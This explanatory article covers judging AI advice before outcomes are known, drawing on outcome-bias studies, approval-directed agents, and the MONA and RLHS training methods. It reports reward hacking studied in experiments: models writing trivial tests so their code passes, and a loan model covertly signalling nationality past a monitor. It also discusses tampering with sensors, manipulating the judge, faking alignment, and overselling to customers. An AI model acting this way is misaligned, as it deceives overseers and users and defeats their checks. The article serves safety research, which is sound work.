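# Ex-ante evaluation tools for human supervisors of AI advice: how people can judge a decision before its outcome is known

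## What does it mean to judge a decision before its outcome is known?

Ex-ante evaluation means judging a decision by what people can know before the outcome, while ex-post evaluation means judging it by the outcome itself. The distinction is old in law, medicine and the study of decision-making. It now matters to people who train and supervise AI systems that recommend plans, because they have to score or approve plans whose results may be years away.

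*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) compares two ways to train an AI business adviser. The post explains how Ought, a machine-learning lab, thinks developers should train AI. In an outcome-based design, developers train a neural network to decide on trades, product launches and hiring, and they score it on business returns or another long-term measure. The network learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. In a process-based design, the network imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools for "a thorough ex-ante evaluation" before the returns are known.

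The outcome-based adviser would learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well each attempt went. Training then makes actions that received more reward more likely. Ought bases this adviser on MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. One part of MuZero maps a state and an action to a next state, as a model of the world would, but training tunes all the parts jointly for reward, so this part need not correspond to anything a person could interpret. A director who inspected a MuZero-style adviser to see why it favoured a product launch might find nothing they could understand.

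Outcome-based supervision means training or selecting AI by its measured final results, whereas process-based supervision uses the quality of its steps and reasons. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Process-based supervision overlaps with ex-ante evaluation, but the two differ because a supervisor can judge a proposal in advance without examining the reasoning behind it.

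Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall somewhere between the two designs. Their intermediate business adviser imitates actions that people chose ex ante, but when several actions look about equally good, it uses predicted long-term results to pick one. Ought's copy of the post (2022) calls this component a "black-box predictor", meaning that nobody can inspect how it reaches its predictions. Because the predictor only breaks ties, its mistakes can only lead to a worse choice among options the supervisor already finds acceptable. The post describes similar hybrids for other tasks. A search engine could follow a process that people designed, with user ratings setting only the weights in one small network. A question-answering system could learn to write search queries from ratings of its final answers and learn everything else from human demonstrations.

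### The argument for supervising process

Ought gives two main reasons to prefer process. One is that many of the most important tasks, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades or choosing a policy on AI, have almost no outcome data. Outcome data are plentiful for tasks like keeping people watching videos and persuading them in short conversations. If developers can train AI only on outcomes, it will get better at these tasks first.

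The other reason is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Any measure of success is a stand-in for what people care about, so an adviser scored on this year's returns could do well by pushing costs into next year. Ought worries that much more capable systems might find it easiest to raise their scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

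Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in computer vision and language processing, developers began with structured systems and then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which did far better. They also admit that one could almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it directly for that measure. One commenter on the post asked why the people who maintain a process-based system would resist the pressure to do that. Another doubted that process-based systems are safer, because a system optimised for a known outcome may be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-written code, and concluded that scarce human attention might be better used to specify the outcome. This objection is strong where results come quickly and measure the right thing, but the results of a product launch or a vaccine policy usually do neither.

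### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even a perfect measure of the outcome is a poor measure of the decision. Suppose Anna and Ben each bet £10 on the roll of a separate fair die. Anna wins £10 if her die shows 1 to 4 and loses £10 otherwise, so she gains (4/6 × £10) − (2/6 × £10) = £3.33 on average. Ben wins only on a 1 or a 2, so he loses £3.33 on average. Anna chose well and Ben chose badly, whatever they roll, and any competent gambler could see this beforehand. Yet the results of one round rank the two decisions correctly in only four cases out of nine, when Anna wins and Ben loses. In another four, both win or both lose, so the results don't separate them. In the remaining case (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), Anna loses and Ben wins, so the results rank them the wrong way round.

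People judge decisions by their results anyway. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants all the probabilities that a decision-maker had known, told them how things turned out, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. The outcome added nothing about what the decision-maker knew, so any effect it had on the rating was a mistake, known as outcome bias.

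In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

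Another experiment used gambles, so that hidden medical knowledge could not affect the ratings. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing, although the instructions said that a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when he declined it. Participants rated his choice to take the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

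The last experiment comes closest to the problem of trusting an adviser. Students imagined a classmate choosing between decks of cards for both of them, then said how willing they would be to let the classmate choose again. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Switching makes more sense after a loss from the unknown deck than after a win, so students' trust tended to rise after the worse decision and fall after the better one.

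A much larger replication supports the main effect but complicates its interpretation. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart-surgery case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked had thought outcomes should not count, yet they still showed the bias. In the replication, most participants thought outcomes should count. Only 44 thought they should not, and they too favoured the successful decision. For many people, then, judging by results seems to be a rule they endorse rather than a mistake.

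Knowing the outcome also changes what people believe was foreseeable. This is hindsight bias, which Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's view of the world. The original experiments date from 1975 and are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Those who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who were told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38%, compared with 21% among those who were not told an outcome. Across all the events and outcomes tested, people rated an outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely on average when they were told it had happened. Asking people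 to answer as if they did not know the outcome barely helped, and the gap was still 9.2 points.

The replication record for hindsight bias is weaker. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Hindsight bias also differs from outcome bias. It changes the probability that people assign to an outcome, while Baron and Hershey held the probabilities fixed and found that people's judgments of the decision still changed with the outcome. Both biases can affect a board that reviews a failed launch.

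Baron and Hershey name two situations in which it is still right to consider outcomes when judging a decision. A run of results can correct mistaken beliefs about probabilities, and a result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew and the judge did not. They say outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they know. This may well be true of an AI adviser, since it can draw on far more information than its supervisor and its training may reward it for making plans look attractive. So the case for ex-ante evaluation has to rest on how many outcomes a supervisor would need to see and what losses they would bring.

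### How many outcomes it takes to tell two advisers apart

Suppose one adviser is right 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and a firm wants to detect the difference from results alone. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the advisers were equally good, the firm would wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time; if the ten-point gap is real, the firm would find it 80% of the time. The number of decisions needed from each adviser is approximately

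n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)²

Here 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80%, and 0.55 is the average of the two success rates. The bracket is 1.379 + 0.589 = 1.968. Squaring it gives 3.87, and dividing by 0.01 gives 387, so the firm needs about 390 decisions from each adviser.

The number is large because each result is weak evidence of which adviser is better. The better adviser is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed on a given decision (0.60 ÷ 0.50), so someone who starts at even odds that an adviser is the better one moves only to 55% after seeing one success. Halving the gap quadruples the number of decisions needed, so telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,560 decisions per adviser.

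The formula also assumes that the results are independent, and business results rarely are. Ten launches in the same recession may all fail for one reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

The firm would also wait years for its answer. At one decision a week, 390 decisions take seven and a half years. If each decision takes two years to show its result, the firm has its answer after nine and a half years, long after anyone would still be using the same AI system. Reinforcement learning can update a system without a significance test, but it is affected by the same noise and needs many attempts to average it out. MuZero could play as many games as its developers had computing power for, whereas a firm cannot launch the same product a thousand times.

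Finally, no one can responsibly collect this data when a single mistake could do irreversible harm, such as bankrupting the firm or killing a patient. Over 390 decisions, even the better adviser would be wrong about 156 times. A clean record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An adviser whose every decision carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe has a 68% chance (0.999 to the power 390) of getting through all 390 without one.

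### Who judges, and what the judgement is for

When people judge AI advice in advance, the adviser is the AI system that recommends a plan or action, and the supervisor is the person who approves, rejects or scores it. The evaluation tool is any aid, usually another AI system, that helps the supervisor judge the proposal. For example, it might forecast a new product's sales, list the flaws in the launch plan, or split a large decision into steps that a person can check. The supervisor still makes the final judgment, but a bad forecast from the tool can lead to a bad judgment, just as a bad plan from the adviser can.

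Approval, the supervisor's judgement of a proposal in advance, can serve as a reward in training or as permission to act.

The training use builds on learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models then score responses during training. The training therefore relies on human opinion instead of a measured result. People can give this feedback before or after they see an outcome. For example, a rater gives foresight feedback by scoring a launch plan on how good it seems, or hindsight feedback by scoring it after seeing the real or simulated sales.

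Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes a design that uses human approval to train an AI but doesn't require approval before every step. He attributes the idea to Holden Karnofsky, and later work calls it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The AI thinks in a closed environment, with no access to the internet or people, and then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. For a small share of proposals, people freeze the system and judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out. Their verdict trains only the thinking the AI did since its previous step. The other proposals may go ahead without a human check.

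Byrnes agrees that the method trains an AI to propose steps that look better than they are, and he expects its explanations to become manipulative, or even disinformation, where the auditors can't check the facts. He tends to accept Karnofsky's reply that this fault is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI for what it gets away with in the world. He also had trouble with the word "process", because each proposed step is the product of thinking that nobody has seen, so what counts as process at one level is an outcome at the level below.

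A supervisor's errors matter differently when verdicts are used to train an AI adviser than when they are used to give permission to act. In training, random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but the adviser learns to exploit a consistent mistake, such as trusting confident sales projections too readily. When the supervisor is approving actions, a single wrong approval is enough to let a harmful one through, however accurate the supervisor is on average. Training also requires verdicts on only a sample of proposals, and the supervisor can spend days on each one, even on plans that nobody will ever carry out. Approval has to cover every action that could do serious harm, and the supervisor has to decide while the work waits.

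## Why train AI on what looks good in advance rather than on what worked?

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which choose actions by how highly a person would rate them. In his example, an AI system called Arthur estimates the rating a person called Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't search for actions whose results Hugh would like. In chess, it would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if other moves would win.

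This limits what Arthur can achieve, because an action has to look good to Hugh as well as to Arthur. Christiano accepted the limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If developers give a capable system a slightly wrong goal, the system has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, but will have no reason to hide it unless Hugh approves of concealment.

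Christiano later argued that actions are also easier to judge than outcomes. Suppose Arthur must choose between two closed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh has to know where the diamond is to judge the outcome, but he can judge Arthur's choice by working out only which box was more likely to hold it, given the evidence Arthur had.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100. Crossing now has an expected rating of (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

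### How hindsight feedback can reward manipulation

An AI system's actions can change the person who later judges them, and more data cannot fix this problem with hindsight feedback. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening.

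The report also describes a case in which the cameras work perfectly. An AI system could show someone an advertisement that leaves them obsessed with paperclips and happy about it. People who judge the predicted result beforehand can see that they don't want to become like that, and they reject the advertisement. Someone who has already been changed by it would approve, so training on their verdict would reward the system for changing the person who judges it.

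Outcome data can still be useful in this scheme. In the training method that Christiano and his co-authors describe, the predictor learns from what happened after past actions. People then judge whether the predicted results of a new action are desirable before anyone carries it out, so the action hasn't affected the people judging it.

A supervisor who doesn't understand the prediction can end up judging the decision by how things seem to turn out, as in hindsight. If the predicted future is full of strange technologies and customs, the supervisor might check only whether the people in it seem happy, and the people in the paperclip case would pass that check. That case is a thought experiment, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often training would produce such behaviour.

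### Reward hacks that take one step and reward hacks that take several

The most developed version of approval-based training comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, the AI earns a high reward with one undesired action, such as telling a user what the user already believes because raters like agreement. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

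A business adviser could do this by proposing a sales report that leaves out returns, then recommending a product that sells well but most customers send back. The report earns little by itself, and the product would look bad in a report that counted returns.

MONA is meant to leave an AI system with only single-step hacks to find. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones. They can also lead into situations no person has seen before, where nobody knows what a given action will do. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that developers can choose steps small enough to limit the harm any one of them could do. They think a single-step hack is more likely to produce useless behaviour than dangerous behaviour.

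### What MONA changes in training

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" here means that training ignores what happens after the current step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its action at step i maximises

rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T]

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces the whole bracket with a single number, so that the action maximises

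rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training no longer looks ahead. Any foresight that the system learns from the reward has to come through the supervisor's judgement.

Suppose the supervisor gives an honest sales report 5 points and a misleading one 4. The honest report leads to a product launch that scores 6, while the misleading one leads to a launch that scores 9. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the honest report with 5 + 6 = 11 and the misleading one with 4 + 9 = 13, so it favours the misleading report even though the supervisor preferred the honest one. MONA leaves out the launch scores when it trains the choice of report, so it favours the honest report, 5 to 4.

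Scoring each step isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacks if rewards from later steps still influence what the system learns about earlier ones, as they do in some forms of process-based supervision. Such training favours steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, which can include steps that set up a hack. MONA uses the same kind of scores but stops later rewards from influencing what the system learns about earlier steps.

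Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. They say an agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could earn more by controlling it directly. They find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and looking for a path from the agent's decision, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent gains nothing at step one from arranging a higher reward, or a more generous supervisor, at step five.

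The theorem doesn't rule out manipulation of the approval itself, because an agent can still earn more by making a supervisor think that its current action will turn out well, whether or not that is true. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained system will avoid multi-step hacks. A system could stumble on one whose every step happens to look good, or it could have picked up goals that its training never rewarded.

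### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to make multi-step hacking possible. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback, so any difference in results came from whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation and measured the real quality of the code with separate tests not used in training.

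Ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher training reward than MONA, but it produced code that did worse on separate tests. This pattern held across ten training runs for each method. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

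MONA produced better tests because its training gave the model no incentive to make them easier, not because it used a better judge. Neither method penalised narrow tests. The result also depends on an artificial starting point. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what the model learned.

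The second setting tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. Gemini summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

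Models trained with MONA and models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA models scored about 0.4, but the ordinarily trained models scored higher, which should have been impossible without information about nationality. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained models then performed much worse, while the MONA models performed the same. The ordinarily trained models had learned to pass on nationality through the wording of summaries that seemed neutral to the monitor.

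In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality raised the model's reward. The model still left nationality out of the summary and signalled it covertly, so the penalty can't have taught it to hide the information. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding final results can produce hidden signalling, but weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties drive it.

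The third setting was a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. It was meant to push in one box, which the camera would detect, ending the episode. The agent could instead block the camera with a box, then push in both. This always scored higher, because the second box added 1 point and the extra moves could lose the agent at most half a point in an episode limited to 50 moves.

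Here the researchers varied the quality of the approval by calculating how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended, then adding random noise to imitate a supervisor with poor foresight. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera. With noisier approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large noise, the researchers found a range of look-ahead distances that gave good performance without hacking.

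When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, agents had to look further ahead to solve the task, but one-step training led to less hacking than it did with very noisy approval. This fits their account of MONA, in which ignoring later rewards prevents hacking and approval makes the agent competent. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behavior.

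Random noise is a mild test, however, because human supervisors also make the consistent mistakes that an AI system learns to exploit.

The researchers also tried an auction setting, which they left out of their main results. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since they didn't learn the hack, MONA had nothing to prevent. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, but the result shows that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find the hack its designers expect.

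### Why approval must not come from results

Basing approval on evidence of what an action leads to may seem safer. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen model, which training no longer changed, made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Researchers call this a roll-out because it plays the task forward from the current step.

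The hacking came back. The model learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model accepted or rejected applicants based on their nationality, though neither model mentioned it. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too.

Freezing the decision-maker had stopped the model from coordinating with its future self. But the summary still affected the frozen model's decision, and that decision set the reward. In the theorem's terms, the roll-out restored a path from the action, through later events, to the reward. Any wording that produced a higher score received more approval, whether or not a person would have seen a good reason for it.

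The researchers used the same technique to check whether the original hack took two steps. They gave the ordinarily trained model's summaries to a frozen model and compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well, so the hack needed only one step, slanting the summary. Later, the trained model did much better because it had also learned to read its own signals, which made the hack a multi-step one.

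### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval score, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Methods further down the list base the score more on what the AI achieves and less on what the supervisor understands.

1. **The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** They approve an action if it would help them do so. This gives the AI little room to pursue a plan the supervisor doesn't understand, but it also rules out any plan the supervisor couldn't complete.

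2. **The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on.** People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised, so this allows the AI to do more. It still excludes actions whose value the supervisor can't see. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

3. **The supervisor delegates the prediction.** A research team or a prediction market may be able to assess plans that one person can't. The danger is that the predictors foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack. In the loan experiment, for example, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, which the supervisor would then turn into approval.

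4. **The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator or in the real world.** The reward they earn determines the approval. This tests their expectations against results and blocks hacks that they would almost never complete. But the AI can learn to steer them into completing a hack without realising it, as happened with the frozen loan model.

5. **The AI finishes the task in a simulator.** The supervisor can see what the AI's own plan would achieve, including parts they couldn't have carried out. Training then has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining protection is that the AI can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

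6. **The AI finishes the task in the real world.** If the supervisor uses the final rewards to make the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. It has all the performance and none of the protection.

The experiments test only part of this list, and the researchers leave a full comparison to future work. The order is based on an argument about incentives, and a well-made simulator might do better on a particular task than a supervisor who predicts badly. Other researchers have proposed showing raters simulated outcomes to reduce flattery, a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

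In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one author recommends that someone supervising an AI that uses a computer still see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes and should be safe, because it doesn't reveal how the whole task turns out.

The supervisor can also put far more work into approval than the AI puts into the action. They can ask the AI to explain itself, commission research or spend thousands of hours studying the likely consequences. However, explanations give the AI another way to make a bad action look good.

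### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A separate penalty for long code removed the advantage of doing this.

The size of a step therefore determines how much MONA can prevent. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as the supervisor can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself. If a business adviser submits the sales forecast, supplier and measure of success for a product launch as one proposal, a trick that links them counts as a single step. If it submits them separately, the supervisor can judge the measure of success before any product depends on it.

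If the steps are very small, a supervisor may have no idea whether a single click is useful, and approving thousands of clicks takes a long time. One author suggests letting an AI that operates a computer take perhaps 100 clicks per step. But a highly capable system might do a lot of damage in 100 clicks, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how small its steps would have to be.

Developers can also take a middle course between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning by counting the real rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the grid experiment, looking further ahead generally improved performance but made hacking more common. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead before it started hacking. In practice, developers wouldn't know how complicated the easiest hack was, so they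 would have to guess cautiously.

Looking further ahead can lower even the measured reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent that considers one step earns 91 points, while an agent that considers two steps earns −91 because the route that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

### What the method gives up

An AI system trained on what looks good in advance won't learn a brilliant plan if its supervisor can't see why it would work. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder, but it was an excellent move. A supervisor who scored moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

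Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, but reply that move 37 was good because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. Where the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, a supervisor can't tell whether an incomprehensible plan with a high score is a discovery or a hack. Their reply doesn't justify using MONA for Go itself, where ordinary reinforcement learning already optimises the right thing.

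The limit also leaves room for the agent to outperform the expert. The MONA paper proves that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as one that copies the expert. This is because the agent can compare all available actions on that measure, including ones the expert wouldn't have thought of. If the supervisor had perfect foresight, the agent would match the best possible agent. These proofs assume that approval is accurate, which is hard to achieve with a human supervisor.

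In his 2023 account of the design, Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability. He agrees that the design prevents one important failure, in which training repeatedly rewards small, unnoticed attempts to gain power until they become large ones. But he doubts that an AI trained this way could do anything very significant.

His main reason is that the supervisor lacks the AI's knowledge of the project. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This might be exactly the right question, but a supervisor would need to understand much of the design to know that. They would also have to distinguish it from thousands of similar questions that wouldn't help, because training rewards the AI only for how useful its questions look. Checking one step properly could require redoing much of the project.

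Byrnes sees a related problem when an AI seeks information. It might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The supervisor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but can't see whether the AI is. Training would then favour requests that seem informative to the supervisor over ones that fill gaps in the AI's knowledge.

In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author is more optimistic about ordinary tasks. If an AI is booking a restaurant table and the supervisor wrongly approves a click on the menu, the supervisor can see the mistake in the history and approve going back, so the AI would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The co-author also points out that real performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments.

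Those results don't answer Byrnes's objection, which is about projects in which the AI knows far more than its supervisor. None of the experiments involved such a project. Both tasks had only two steps, and a separate model could judge the first step from a short text. A restaurant booking is just as easy to follow.

### Does approval only move the problem?

Richard Ngo challenged this approach in "Arguments against myopic training" (2020). He argued that to approve useful actions, a supervisor has to predict where they will lead and judge how good that would be. The supervisor is then doing the same calculation as reinforcement learning, but with predictions in place of real results. Ngo saw little reason to expect that to be safer.

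He supported this with a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The long-run value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the best next action is worth max M(s′, a′), adding γ times that amount to R gives back exactly M(s, a). An agent that maximises the long-run total of R will therefore prefer the same actions as one that maximises M one step at a time. For any approval scores, some ordinary reward function recommends the same behaviour.

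Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, replied that the two kinds of feedback go wrong in different ways when people make small mistakes. Money and power help with almost any goal, so a slightly wrong reward can favour seizing them. A slightly wrong approval score is unlikely to have that effect, because the supervisor would have to approve of each step towards seizing power. The equivalence doesn't contradict this, since people don't write reward functions by starting with approval scores and applying the formula.

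Ngo answered that a supervisor's mistakes aren't independent. If the supervisor wrongly believes that some future situation would be excellent, they will approve of every step that leads to it. Ngo also thought that supervisors of very capable systems would have to judge actions by their predicted consequences. Shah thought that people often use habits and rules instead, and that a supervisor with AI help could stay ahead of the system in training.

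Ngo's point about linked mistakes is a serious concern for any supervisor who approves plans based on a forecast. But approval still removes one way for bad plans to arise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, trial and error can find a harmful plan that nobody has thought of, as it did with the trivial programming tests. Under MONA, training favours a plan only if each step already looks useful to the supervisor. This protects against plans that exploit gaps in the supervisor's knowledge, but the supervisor can still approve a bad plan because of a mistaken belief.

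Ngo and Shah agreed that training a system one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time. A system that has to predict its supervisor's approval may need to reason about the distant future, since the supervisor does. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training for long-term goals makes this more likely. He thinks this is also true of short training episodes meant to produce long-term planning.

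Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a real limitation. MONA might still produce a system that reasons about its own situation and chooses a single action that commits its later selves to a goal of its own, even though training wouldn't reward it for doing so. Karnofsky, from whom Byrnes took the design, thinks this is noticeably less likely than a system learning to pursue unintended outcomes because training rewarded them. Byrnes disagrees and expects developers will need ways to shape a system's motives directly. He says his view depends on future AI relying heavily on reinforcement learning with an internal model of the world.

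### Use since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025 but did not recommend it for the AI systems of the time. They thought better monitoring was a more sensible first step, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Training a system against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection.

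Neither the paper nor the accompanying post reports that Google DeepMind had trained a commercial model with MONA. One commenter asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked so well. An author who worked at one of those companies declined to speculate in public, but said he didn't assume that AI companies had already adopted every useful idea.

In the discussion under the post, a commenter wanted to see MONA tested on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to hack, with performance closer to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The authors agreed, but said they had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project and found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other work and hoped that others would continue. Outside researchers can run the grid experiment with the published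 code and rebuild the loan applications from the paper's description, but the language-model training used proprietary methods that the team couldn't share.

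## Can simulated outcomes correct a supervisor's mistaken expectations?

Foresight feedback depends on what the rater expects to happen, and an AI adviser can change those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards overselling. A customer told that a television has every feature they need will probably rate the adviser highly at the end of the conversation, and that rating goes into training even if the television later disappoints them. The adviser learns to invent or exaggerate good features and play down bad ones, a pattern the researchers call "positive illusion".

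Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation addresses this problem by delaying the rating. The adviser gives its advice and the customer makes a choice. A model then simulates what follows, such as a television arriving without the promised screen, so the adviser can learn from a bad purchase without anyone actually making one. The rater scores the advice after seeing the simulated result.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

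Liang and colleagues define two quantities. Let s be the state of the world, including which televisions have an 8K screen, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the customer's expected utility, a measure of how well things go for them, if the world is s and they act on z. The foresight value is

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

where b is what the customer believes after talking to the adviser. The hindsight value is

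V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

where P is what the simulator predicts from its own information, w. The adviser's words change z. In the foresight value, they therefore affect both what the customer does and what the customer expects to come of it. In the hindsight value, they affect only what the customer does, provided that developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

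In the shopping experiments, buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

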